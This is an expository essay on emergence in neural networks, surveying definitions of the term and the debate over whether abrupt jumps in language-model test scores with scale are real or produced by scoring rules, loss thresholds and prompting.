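# Emergence in Neural Networks and the Scale at Which to Describe Them

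## What emergence and scale of description mean

A system of many interacting parts shows emergence when it has properties that no single part has. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a survey of the idea across the sciences, gives the example of water, which is wet although a single water molecule is not. Researchers who study artificial neural networks (mathematical functions with many numbers that a training procedure adjusts using data) borrowed the term from physics and philosophy. Some use it for abilities that appear suddenly in larger networks, and others for abilities that nobody set out to train. Still others use it roughly as physicists do, for a simple description of a system that leaves out most of the detail but still predicts the system's behavior. Much of the dispute over whether neural networks show emergence comes from switching between these meanings.

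Three-digit addition is a convenient example. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) presented GPT-3, a family of eight OpenAI language models (networks that continue a given text), the largest with 175 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters. Brown and colleagues gave each model 2,000 random problems, each preceded by a few solved examples, and counted an answer as right only if it matched exactly. The models got 1% correct at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025). GPT-3 had no model between the last two sizes, so the scores cannot show whether accuracy jumped somewhere in that range or rose steadily across it.

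These figures are out of date. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports 98.5% to 100% accuracy on simple addition for three models with only 7 to 9 billion parameters. Current models do make errors on much longer numbers. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested frontier models on numbers of up to 100 digits, with 100 problems at each length, and found that most already make a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits.

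The series 1, 8, 80 concerns model size, meaning the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the computation used in training. Those scores don't show how a network adds. Finding out requires changing the scale of description, which is how finely one describes a network of fixed size. "This model gets 80% of sums right" is a very coarse description. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) goes a step finer and examines which procedure Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, follows for numbers of different lengths. It found that the model had not learned the general rules one would expect of a good adder. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) goes finer still. It uses probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's internal values, to test, for instance, whether those values reveal a carry in the units, tens or hundreds place. The finest level of description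 is that of the billions of individual parameters. Researchers use "scale" both for making a network bigger and for describing it more finely, although either can change without the other.

### The parts of a language model, and how to intervene on them

A language model works on tokens, chunks of text that may be a whole word, part of a word or a run of digits. (GPT-3's tokens averaged about 0.7 words.) Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Its parameters, also called weights, start out as random numbers, and training adjusts them in small steps so as to lower the training loss, the average penalty for giving a low probability to the token that really came next:

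$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $T$ is the number of tokens. GPT-3's training text had 300 billion tokens, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. A random seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing the seed produces a different network even when the rest of the training setup stays the same.

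GPT-3 and its successors are transformers. A transformer holds a vector, a list of numbers, for each token position and sends these vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer has several attention heads. A head computes how much weight to give to each earlier token and copies information over from the tokens with high weight. The layer also has a block of simple units called neurons, which works on each position separately. Heads and neurons add their outputs to the vector instead of overwriting it, and the running total is the residual stream. One layer thus does roughly this, where $x$ is the residual stream, $a_h$ the output of head $h$ and $m$ that of the neurons:

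$$x_{\text{after}} = x_{\text{before}} + \sum_h a_h + m$$

Activations are all the values the network computes on the way from input to output. Weights stay the same once training ends, while activations vary with the input. A component is a neuron, a head or a whole layer treated as one unit. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out some computation. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations.

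A probe can show that information about a carry is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. Testing that requires changing the activations. If one attention head seems to pass the carry to the hundreds place in 556 + 497 = 1053, an experimenter can ablate the head by replacing its output with zero, or with its average over many problems, and check whether the answer is still right. The average is often better, because a zero can put later layers into a state that never occurs in normal use, and the resulting error is then weak evidence about what the head does.

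Activation patching uses two runs of the network on different problems. The second problem might be 512 + 413 = 925, which has the same hundreds digits as the first but no carry. The experimenter records the head's activation on the first problem and inserts it at the same place in the second run. If the answer changes from 925 to 1025, the head transmits something like "add one to the hundreds". Patching therefore shows which difference between two inputs a component carries, whereas ablation shows only whether the component matters for a task. Results from both methods cover only the inputs tested.

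### Three uses of one word

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent when smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph of performance against model size, they write, performance stays near chance up to some threshold and then rises well above chance, which could not have been predicted by extending the curve for the smaller models. Taken literally, their definition also covers an ability that appears gradually over a thousandfold increase in size. In practice, researchers look for the sharp rise from near chance, which can be called abrupt emergence.

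The threshold for an ability varies between model families and depends on how much improvement counts as a jump. On an arithmetic test that includes three-digit addition, Wei and colleagues place it at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 and at 68 billion for LaMDA, a Google model family. They also place the threshold for three-digit addition alone at 13 billion parameters in GPT-3, although the model of that size got only 8% of the problems right. That choice is defensible because a blind guess among nearly 2,000 possible answers almost never succeeds, but a reader who saw accuracy go from 1% to 8% to 80% in successive models would have put the threshold at the third. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that better training data may lower a threshold and that no single number captures model size.

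Untrained-for emergence is an ability or behaviour that no one designed the training to produce, whether or not it appears suddenly. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text, and the model also learned to do some arithmetic. To check whether it had memorised the sums, Brown and colleagues searched its training data for the test problems in two common notations and found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions. The model's wrong answers also often came from failing to carry a digit. Both findings suggest calculation rather than recall, but I would not draw any further conclusion from the search.

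 The same data may well hold thousands of other sums, along with any number of schoolbook explanations of carrying.

Coarse-grained emergence is the physicists' sense. Rizi (2026), in *What is emergence, after all?*, puts it in terms of a map that takes many detailed states to one summary state:

$$F: (x_1,\dots,x_N) \mapsto (X_1,\dots,X_{N'}), \qquad N' < N$$

Such a map is a coarse-graining, and emergence is present if the summary variables $X$ still allow predictions after most of the detail in $x$ is discarded. Temperature, the textbook case, replaces the speeds of all the particles in a gas with one number proportional to their average squared speed. Its relative fluctuation is about $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is 10% for 100 particles, too large for temperature to be a good summary, but only about three parts in a trillion for $10^{23}$ particles. Rizi calls the arrival of multi-digit arithmetic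 in large language models a digital analogue of this. This is premature by his own definition, because a rise in scores with model size does not identify a map $F$ or any summary variables.

Physicists and AI researchers both trace their use of "emergence" to Anderson's *More Is Different* (1972). Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that one could therefore reconstruct the world from them. Physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity 30 years before they explained it. His simplest example is the ammonia molecule, a pyramid that turns inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which has the same shape and is twice as heavy, inverts at a tenth of that rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody has observed it inverting at a measurable rate. For a sugar molecule of about 40 atoms, the idea of inversion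 no longer makes sense, and chemists treat its shape as fixed. The inversion rate falls gradually across this series, and by the end a different description is the right one. Anderson also discusses mathematically sharp transitions, but only in the limit of infinitely large systems.

Philosophers also distinguish between weak and strong emergence. In *Strong and Weak Emergence* (2006), David Chalmers called a phenomenon strongly emergent if it arises from a lower level but truths about it do not follow, even in principle, from truths about that level. He called it weakly emergent if it is merely unexpected given the lower-level principles. Chalmers thought consciousness was the only clear case of strong emergence. No computation in a neural network is strongly emergent, because the weights and the input determine the output (or the probabilities from which the program draws it), and anyone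 who has the weights can run the network. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), Mark Bedau used a stricter test, under which a property of the whole is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the parts and their interactions, but only by simulating them step by step.

Bedau's sense of emergence conflicts with the physicists' sense. If the only way to learn what a network will answer is to run it, the answer is weakly emergent for Bedau, and there is no useful coarse-graining. If somebody finds a simple higher-level rule that predicts the answer, the network has coarse-grained emergence but, on a strict reading, is no longer emergent in Bedau's sense. The philosopher Humphreys describes a similar effect in *Conceptual Emergence and Neural Networks*. Researchers translated the internal layers of an image-recognition network back into pictures and found edges, then combinations of edges. Humphreys judged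 that this orderly build-up undermined the initial impression of emergence. He doubts that a single account will soon cover all the concepts of emergence in use.

Actual cases can also fit one sense of emergence without fitting the others. GPT-3 could undo some kinds of scrambling in words, a task so artificial that Brown and colleagues thought it unlikely to occur in the training data. Its scores generally rose smoothly with model size, so the ability was untrained-for but not abrupt. (Wei and colleagues list a similar task from another test collection among the abrupt ones, so whether an ability counts as abrupt can depend on the version of the test.) Eight-digit addition with a "scratchpad" was both abrupt and trained for. Researchers deliberately trained LaMDA models to write out intermediate steps, and Wei and colleagues report that this helped only in models with about 40 million parameters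 or more. Temperature, the standard example of the coarse-grained sense, involves neither training nor a jump.

### Why a jump in scores may not be emergence

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, want to reserve "emergence" for its coarse-grained sense. At minimum, they require a compressed description that predicts the system without the lower-level details. For example, engineers describe a fluid by its mass and pressure instead of tracking molecules. This simplification doesn't require a discontinuity, so emergence in this sense doesn't require a jump in scores.

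A sudden jump in performance is also not sufficient for emergence. A computer program may fail every test until its author adds the last control loop and then pass them all, but no one would call its success emergent. Krakauer and colleagues distrust the comparison with water freezing, because temperature is a single quantity that an experimenter can adjust, while "scale" on an AI graph stands for an enormous body of interdependent text, billions of interdependent weights, or both. Some jumps become gradual under a different scoring rule. Most importantly, a score measures only external behaviour, so a sudden rise in it doesn't show whether anything inside the network has reorganised.

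They hold that the term typically applies when at least some of five conditions are met:

1. Scaling: with more parts of a generic kind, a new internal organisation arises that allows a more economical description.
2. Criticality: the system changes rapidly or discontinuously, as in a phase transition, and the new organisation again lends itself to a new description.
3. Compression: the system forms compressed internal representations and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently.
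4. Novel bases: the system finds a new internal "alphabet" of elements with which to encode regularities.
5. Generalisation: abilities from one task serve to solve different ones.

The list includes abruptness, under criticality, but it counts only together with a new organisation that somebody can describe. For three-digit addition in GPT-3, the published scores give no evidence on the first four conditions, because they measure only the network's outputs, and they give a little on the fifth. A model that had the general method should handle longer numbers, but the largest GPT-3's accuracy fell from 80% at three digits to about 25% at four and under 10% at five. This suggests a partial method at best, though a model with the right method and a small chance of error at each digit would also do worse on longer sums.

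Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish "knowledge-out" from "knowledge-in" systems. In knowledge-out systems, such as those studied in physics and chemistry, large numbers of simple, nearly identical parts interact by simple rules and produce complex structure. Knowledge-in systems, such as organisms, brains, economies and language models, take in structured information from a complex environment, and learning or evolution adjusts their parts individually. Their impressive behaviour may merely reflect the information they took in. Krakauer and colleagues therefore ask for an account of both the property of the whole and the local mechanism that produces it. They add that claims of emergence get weaker the more of the world the training text already describes.

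That is a fair demand, but it is hard to apply. They say that one would hardly call a property emergent if extensive training had "programmed" it. Yet their examples of knowledge-in emergence include flocking birds and the receptive fields of visual neurons, which evolution or learning shaped. They do not say how much shaping would disqualify a property. The question is even harder to answer for language models, because outsiders seldom know what was in the training data.

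Krakauer and colleagues apply this standard to double descent. As a network grows, its loss on new examples (the test loss) can fall, then rise as the network overfits by fitting accidents of its training data, and then fall again. Some researchers have taken the second descent as a sign of emergence because it breaks a steady trend. Krakauer and colleagues disagree because ordinary linear and polynomial regression also show double descent under suitable conditions. The shape of the loss curve depends on how researchers measure or penalise complexity on either side of the point where the model can just fit all its training data, and on how well the training sample covers the variation in the test set.

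This shows only that double descent can occur without reorganisation, which may still take place in neural networks. Krakauer and colleagues allow for that, and find then-unpublished work by Guth and Ménard on an image-processing network more persuasive. In that network, the peak of the loss coincided with a change in the statistics of the weights, from an exponential pattern to one with no characteristic size. Krakauer's group accepts this as an emergent capability because the loss curve came with evidence from inside the network. They find the evidence on language models provocative and incomplete, including that from a network that seems to track the board in Othello. They distinguish these capabilities from emergent intelligence, the flexible use of a few compact ideas on many problems, which they consider unproven in language models.

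Sudden jumps in ability matter even if we accept Krakauer and colleagues' use of the word "emergence". Developers deciding whether to train a larger model, and regulators deciding what to test it for, want to know which abilities it will have. If every smaller model scores near chance on a task, those scores can't be used to predict when a larger model will do better. Wei and colleagues describe a forecast that failed for this reason. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences, when given one solved example. Brown and colleagues suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that redesign, at 540 billion parameters and with roughly eight times GPT-3's training computation.

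Whether PaLM had reorganised internally made no difference to anyone who had relied on the earlier diagnosis, but it would matter for the next forecast. Researchers who notice a jump only afterwards cannot predict from it when another will come. They might be able to if they had a simple theory of what goes on inside the network.

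## Test scores across model sizes

Most claims of abrupt emergence go back to a set of graphs that Wei and colleagues assembled from published test results. Each point represents one trained model. The horizontal axis shows the computation used in training, in floating-point operations, and the vertical axis shows the test score. The curves look much the same with the number of parameters on the horizontal axis, because most developers had increased parameters and computation together.

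The main graphs all use few-shot prompts. A few solved examples precede the new problem, and the model continues the text without any change to its weights. Wei and colleagues show eight abrupt cases from five model families:

| Family | Number of models | Parameters | Training computation of the largest model, relative to the next largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 8 | 125 million to 175 billion | 14 times |
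| LaMDA | 13 | 2.1 million to 137 billion | 5 times |
| Gopher | 4 | 417 million to 280 billion | 43 times |
| Chinchilla | 4 | 417 million to 70 billion | 66 times |
| PaLM | 3 | 8 billion to 540 billion | 9 times |

The gaps in the last column limit what the graphs can show. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with four options per question. The Gopher and Chinchilla models with 7 billion parameters scored around the 25% expected from guessing, and the largest model in each family scored far higher. Neither family had a model in between, so scores could have risen suddenly or gradually across the gap. LaMDA's eleven models below 69 billion parameters give firmer evidence that scores can stay flat over a wide range of sizes.

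Wei and colleagues also sorted the 210 tasks of BIG-bench, a collection of tests contributed by many researchers. Two members of the team judged the curves by eye and labelled a task emergent only if both were confident. They labelled 67 tasks emergent, and on 42 of these no model did better than chance until PaLM. Another 58 tasks improved smoothly, and no model did better than chance on 45 others. The remaining 40 fitted none of these groups, for instance because they had too few examples. Arithmetic and mathematics had a relatively low share of emergent tasks, although some of the first reported cases were arithmetic tasks. Wei and colleagues found no clear pattern in which kinds of task are emergent, and they admit that "near-random" is a matter of judgement.

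The creators of BIG-bench had proposed two numerical measures, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. Linearity is meant to capture steady improvement with model size, and breakthroughness a sudden one. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, use the second under the name "emergence score":

$$B = \frac{\operatorname{sign}(\arg\max_i y_i - \arg\min_i y_i)\,(\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}_i\,(y_i - y_{i-1})^2}}$$

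Here $y_i$ is the score of the $i$-th model in order of size. The numerator is the difference between the best and worst scores, with a minus sign if the best model is smaller than the worst. The denominator is the typical change in score from one model to the next. Four models with scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get $85/10 = 8.5$, while four models with evenly spaced scores get 3.

This measure depends heavily on which small models a family includes. GPT-3's scores of 1%, 8% and 80% on three-digit addition give a value of about 1.5, which is less than the 2 that three evenly spaced scores would give. But GPT-3 also had five smaller models. If their scores had risen to 1% in steps of 0.1 points, that would be the typical step, and the value would be almost 800. The measure can also disagree with human judgement. The BIG-bench paper reported high breakthroughness for a periodic table task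 that Wei and colleagues listed as smoothly improving.

### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

Schaeffer and colleagues offered an explanation for the jumps that needs no sudden change in the models. They start from the observation that the loss of language models falls smoothly as the models grow. Suppose that the loss per token, $\ell$, follows a power law in the number of parameters $N$, with constants $c > 0$ and $\alpha < 0$:

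$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability $p$ that the model gives to the correct token, so

$$p(N) = e^{-\ell(N)}$$

which rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that an answer has $L$ tokens and that the test gives a point only if all of them are right. If errors at different tokens are independent, the probabilities multiply:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^{L}, \qquad \text{expected number of wrong tokens} \approx L(1-p)$$

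For an answer of five tokens, this gives:

| Probability of each correct token | Exact-match accuracy | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.85 | 44% | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

Accuracy rises by more with each row, even though the gains in the probability per token, $p$, get smaller. The number of wrong tokens falls in proportion to the gain in $p$. Accuracy and the number of wrong tokens describe the same outputs, but only accuracy seems to show an ability that is almost absent and then improves rapidly.

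If every answer consisted of three independent digits, the formula would convert GPT-3's accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% on three-digit addition into probabilities of 0.22, 0.43 and 0.93 of getting each digit right. The first increase took about one doubling of model size and the second almost four. Per doubling, accuracy rose faster after 13 billion parameters than before, but the probability per digit rose more slowly. This is only an illustration, because half of the sums have four digits and a missed carry can make several digits wrong at once. Schaeffer and colleagues also say that independence is false, and claim only that the formula's curves look like the published ones.

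The argument is different for multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single choice. The model gets a point if it gives the right option the highest probability. With two options, raising the right option's probability from 0.10 to 0.49 leaves the score at zero, and raising it further to 0.51 gives a full point. If this probability passes 0.5 on many questions at about the same model size, the average score jumps.

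The number of test questions also matters. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% will get all of 100 questions wrong about 90% of the time ($0.999^{100} \approx 0.90$). By the formula above, a model has this success rate if it gets each of five tokens right with probability 0.25, compared with 0.10 for someone guessing digits. The graph would most likely show this model at zero, even though it does much better than guessing. A tester would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing even one correct answer from it.

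### Arithmetic, BIG-bench and image networks

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 and its instruction-trained version, InstructGPT, in the four sizes OpenAI then offered publicly, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. After two solved examples, the models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy jumped at the largest size. Schaeffer and colleagues then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to get the right answer. On this measure, the improvement looked gradual. When they added test questions, they found that every model scored above chance and that accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as $p^L$ implies.

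The last two results are the stronger ones, because the formula predicted them and they don't depend on a change of scoring rule. Calling the line "smooth" is questionable, since it runs through only four points and the last is 26 times as large as the one before. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* also objects that the graph with the extra questions has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% looks modest. This is true, but the logarithmic axis does show that the smaller models scored above zero, and Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence requires smaller models to score near chance.

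For BIG-bench, Schaeffer and colleagues asked which scoring rules produce jumps. Of the 39 rules that the tasks' creators preferred, at most five had any case with a high emergence score. In the list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, over 92% of cases used either exact match or the all-or-nothing multiple-choice grade. This percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks used those two rules, because if nearly all did, nearly all jumps would occur under them whatever the cause. The cut-off for a high score was 100, which the survey calls too strict. It suggests that values from 20 to 100 might also count, though its own example of a discontinuous jump, the four models above, reaches only 8.5.

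They also raised the possibility that some jumps are accidents. With at least 220 tasks, some 40 scoring rules and about ten model families, a few curves would look abrupt by chance. (They put the number of combinations at around a million; the product is nearer 90,000, which is still plenty.)

Finally, they produced jumps on purpose in image networks, where nobody had reported any:

- Small networks learned to compress photographs and restore them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. Schaeffer and colleagues then counted only the images whose error was below a fixed cut-off, and the ability to restore images seemed to appear suddenly.
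- Transformers learned to classify handwritten characters from many alphabets. Accuracy on single characters rose gradually with size, but the share of cases in which three characters in a row were all correct jumped.
- A family of older image networks showed the same effect on handwritten digits when a point required up to five correct digits out of five.

These experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump by itself, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that language models may have emergent abilities and claim only that some of the reported ones look like products of the analysis.

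### When only an exact answer will do

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this, warning that exact match can disguise a series of small improvements as emergence. They checked six BIG-bench tasks on which LaMDA's scores jumped, and on all six, the loss on the correct answer was already improving in models that still scored near chance. But they thought the scoring rule was an incomplete explanation. In a separate comparison of three BIG-bench tasks with written answers, jumps remained under rules that give partial credit, such as BLEU, which counts the word sequences that an answer shares with a reference text. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a rule can give partial credit and still be far from linear. Schaeffer and colleagues simulated BLEU and a similar rule, ROUGE-L-Sum, and found that both change sharply when the error rate per token changes only slightly.

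Another reply is that a score should reflect what the user needs. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* points out that if a model answers 4237 + 5487 with 2724 instead of 9724, it is only one digit off by edit distance but wrong by 7,000. For a user, the model gains the ability to add four-digit numbers when it usually gets the whole answer right, even if the underlying probabilities rose steadily all along. Schaeffer and colleagues grant that the best scoring rule depends on what people want, but they knew of no research on whether human judgements of quality have a threshold.

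A smooth score would still be useful if one could use it to predict a future model's exact-match score, but this doesn't always work. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports on a BIG-bench task in which the model must unscramble a word. Exact-match accuracy jumped, while edit distance improved steadily at first and then levelled off. Edit distance was also only weakly related to exact match, and it barely separated easy questions from hard ones. Forecasts need a measure that is both smooth and closely tied to success, so edit distance gives little idea of when models will start to get exact answers on this task.

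### Plotting ability against training loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted test scores against training loss instead of model size, because size is a poor measure of how much a model has learned. A small model with more or better training can outperform a large one. LLaMA-13B, a Meta model, beat GPT-3 on MMLU with less training computation and a thirteenth of the parameters. Wei and colleagues had similarly found that PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better than chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks on which the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models, both more than twice its size, were near chance.

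Du and colleagues kept the text, tokenization and architecture fixed. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion tokens. They evaluated all the models on twelve tests, six in English and six in Chinese.

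Models with the same loss had almost the same scores, whatever their size. Plotted against training computation, the points for the different sizes didn't line up in this way on most tests. On eight of the twelve tests, scores improved from the beginning as the loss fell, in nearly a straight line (correlations between −0.96 and −0.99). The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam collection called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in words. On these, all three large models stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and then began to improve. Du and colleagues write the relation as

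$$\text{score above chance} = \begin{cases} f(\ell) & \text{if } \ell < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $f$ rises as the loss $\ell$ falls and $\eta$ is the threshold. With a fixed amount of training text, loss falls with model size $N$ as $\ell(N) = \ell_\infty + (N_0/N)^{a}$, where $\ell_\infty$ is the loss that remains however large the model gets. Setting this equal to $\eta$ gives the smallest model that can have the ability:

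$$N_{\min} = N_0\,(\eta - \ell_\infty)^{-1/a}$$

On this account, a threshold in model size results from a threshold in loss, so the size threshold changes when developers train on more text.

To meet Schaeffer's objection, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. One was the probability the model gave to the correct option, which also stayed at chance until the loss reached the threshold. The other was the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make LaMDA's jumps disappear. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities for the options and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. The Brier score began to improve before the threshold, but Du and colleagues argue that this early improvement is not a gain in ability. If the right answers are spread evenly over four options, a model that always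 puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that always gives each option 0.25 scores 0.75. The second model has half the error of the first, even though neither model's probabilities depend on which answer is right.

A good objection to treating the Brier score as evidence of smooth progress is that, in the four LaMDA tasks Schaeffer and colleagues rescored, only the largest model seems to have beaten the score for giving every option equal probability. This comparison is uncertain, because Du and colleagues had to guess how the scores were normalised. Wei and colleagues' loss measurements have a similar weakness. On three multiple-choice tasks, the loss fell for both right and wrong options because larger models avoided extreme probabilities. The two losses diverged only once models reached a certain size, and accuracy rose at the same point. The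 loss on the right answer can therefore fall smoothly while a model still can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Du and colleagues found that scores stay near chance until loss falls below a threshold, then climb gradually. Forecasts based on models above the threshold loss would miss this improvement, though it is less abrupt than a leap from 8% to 80%. Learning how multiple-choice questions work doesn't seem to explain the pattern alone, because scores on RACE, a reading test in much the same format, improved from the start. Du and colleagues think the difficulty of the questions made the difference.

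The evidence for the threshold comes from three large training runs at one company. None of the 28 smaller models got clearly above chance on the four tests. Du and colleagues confirmed the link between loss and scores on two other model families, but they could not confirm the threshold there, because the largest Pythia model, from an open research series, never beat chance on MMLU, and Meta had not released LLaMA's checkpoints. The loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to their set-up, because loss depends on the training text and on how it is split into tokens. They checked continuous measures only for the two exam collections. GSM8K requires an exact final number after several steps of reasoning, so the $p^L$ argument could still explain the flat stretch in its scores.

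Loss may not determine ability once the training text changes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* cites work by Elhady and colleagues (2025) in which two models had the same loss but very different abilities after a shift in the data. Du and colleagues' result therefore holds best for the models they tested, which differed in size but were trained the same way.

### Abilities that depend on the prompt

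Lu and colleagues (2024) questioned whether few-shot tests measure the abilities they are named after. A model shown solved examples may work out from them what to do, which researchers call in-context learning. On this view, a larger model that suddenly passes a logic test may have become better at using examples rather than at logic. Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, could also improve scores by teaching a model to respond in the expected way.

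According to the same survey, Lu and colleagues separated these influences by testing GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon models on 22 tasks with and without examples in the prompt. Without examples, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all tasks except Hindu Knowledge, which depends on memory, and Nonsense Word Grammar, which depends on a grasp of the form of language. Wei and colleagues had listed Nonsense Word Grammar among the tasks that improve smoothly, so Hindu Knowledge was the only task on their list of jumps that did not depend on examples. Lu and colleagues concluded that abilities such as reasoning appear only through in-context learning, and that instruction tuning raises scores without producing real reasoning.

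The experiment shows that a score depends on the prompt as well as the model, and that many of the abilities Wei and colleagues listed may reflect one general skill. If larger models suddenly get better at learning from examples, that abrupt change still needs an explanation. The models in the experiment are also old. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024, solved 96.4% of GSM8K, and according to the survey, conclusions from GPT-3 and its contemporaries may not carry over to models of that kind. The distinction between having an ability and needing a prompt to show it still applies, because a test without the right prompt can miss what a model can do.

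### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have tested both sides of the dispute on newer data, and their results vary with study design. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes a study by Sun and Wang (2025) of two snapshots of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of test results. The first had 1,186 models and six tests, and the second had 4,569 models and six harder tests. Sun and Wang fitted flexible curves of score against model size, allowing for differences in architecture. None of the twelve curves had a sharp transition. Scores rose in waves or U-shapes, and gains became unreliable beyond about 7 billion parameters on the easier tests and 84 billion on the harder ones. On three of the harder tests, including one of competition mathematics, scores even declined.

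Thousands of models are much better evidence than four, but pooling them can hide sharp jumps. If each family's scores jumped at a different size, the average over all families would rise gradually. Sun and Wang's result is therefore evidence against a universal threshold, at a given number of parameters, for abilities such as those in MMLU. It doesn't rule out jumps within a single family, which Wei and colleagues had reported.

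Gu and colleagues (2025) instead controlled the training data. They mixed a small set of invented biographies into a large body of web text and measured how many of the facts a model learned. Below a certain share of biographies in the mixture, models learned practically none, even when each fact had appeared thousands of times. Above that share, they learned many. With the mixture fixed, a similar transition occurred as model size increased. Both transitions also appeared in the loss on held-out text, which is a continuous score, so all-or-nothing scoring can't be the cause. They propose that a model with limited capacity uses it where it reduces the loss most, and so doesn't learn rare facts until it has learned the material that reduces the loss more. The experiment is the clearest evidence in the dispute that a sharp change with model size can be real, but it tested only the memorising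 of facts, and reasoning or arithmetic may not work the same way.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested, presenting Schaeffer's argument beside Wei's definition. The philosopher Havlík (2025) argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that debates over scoring rules, loss thresholds and in-context learning all miss the nature of emergence. He thinks emergence lies in the way many simple neurons together produce abilities that none of them has. He may be right about emergence in that sense, but his argument doesn't settle the narrower question of whether abilities emerge abruptly.

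### Too few models, and one run of each

Both sides have drawn their curves through very few points. Wei and colleagues' graph of Chinchilla on MMLU has one model far above chance, and Schaeffer and colleagues' arithmetic graphs have one model above 7 billion parameters. A sudden jump and a gradual rise can both fit the same points when no models were tested at the sizes in between. More test questions would make each point more precise but would not show how scores change between those sizes.

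Larger models on the horizontal axis may also have been trained on more text. The 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla had ten times as many parameters as the next-largest model and almost seven times as much training text. LaMDA's largest model was trained on 674 billion tokens, the second largest on 292 billion and the third on 132 billion. A jump in scores at the largest model could therefore come from the added parameters, the added text or both. Du and colleagues handled this better by varying size and text separately, and they found that both affected scores through the loss.

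Each point also usually comes from a single training run. Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that runs with different random seeds can end far apart near a threshold. If so, a curve with one run per size may show or hide a jump by chance.

The remedy is to train many models of closely spaced sizes, several times each, and to score them with both exact and continuous measures. Large models take too much computation to train this way, and the models that are small enough score near chance on hard tests. Du and colleagues trained their 28 small models in about 20 days on 256 processors, and those models remained near chance on MMLU. The 32-billion-parameter model took 20 days on 2,048 processors, so ten runs of it would have required about eighty times the computation of all the small models together.

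## Forecasts made from smaller models

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent only if nobody could have predicted it by extending the curve for smaller models. Forecasters can test this by fitting a curve to the small models alone, extending it, and comparing the forecast with the larger model's performance. A successful forecast shows that the ability was predictable, at least over that increase in scale, but a failed one is inconclusive because a finer measurement might have worked.

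What is being forecast also matters. A developer may want to know the next model's average loss on ordinary text, its score on a particular test, or the point at which a model will first beat chance on a task that every existing model fails. Someone who had perfectly forecast the loss of the largest GPT-3 model would still not have known whether it would score 8% or 80% on three-digit addition.

### Average loss

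Loss is the easiest of these to forecast. Researchers usually fit a scaling law, a formula like the one Du and colleagues used for loss and model size, with a further term for the number of training tokens $T$:

$$\ell(N,T) = \ell_\infty + \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{T^{\beta}}$$

As before, $\ell_\infty$ is the loss that further growth cannot remove. The formula describes an average, and a smooth average can hide abrupt gains in individual skills.

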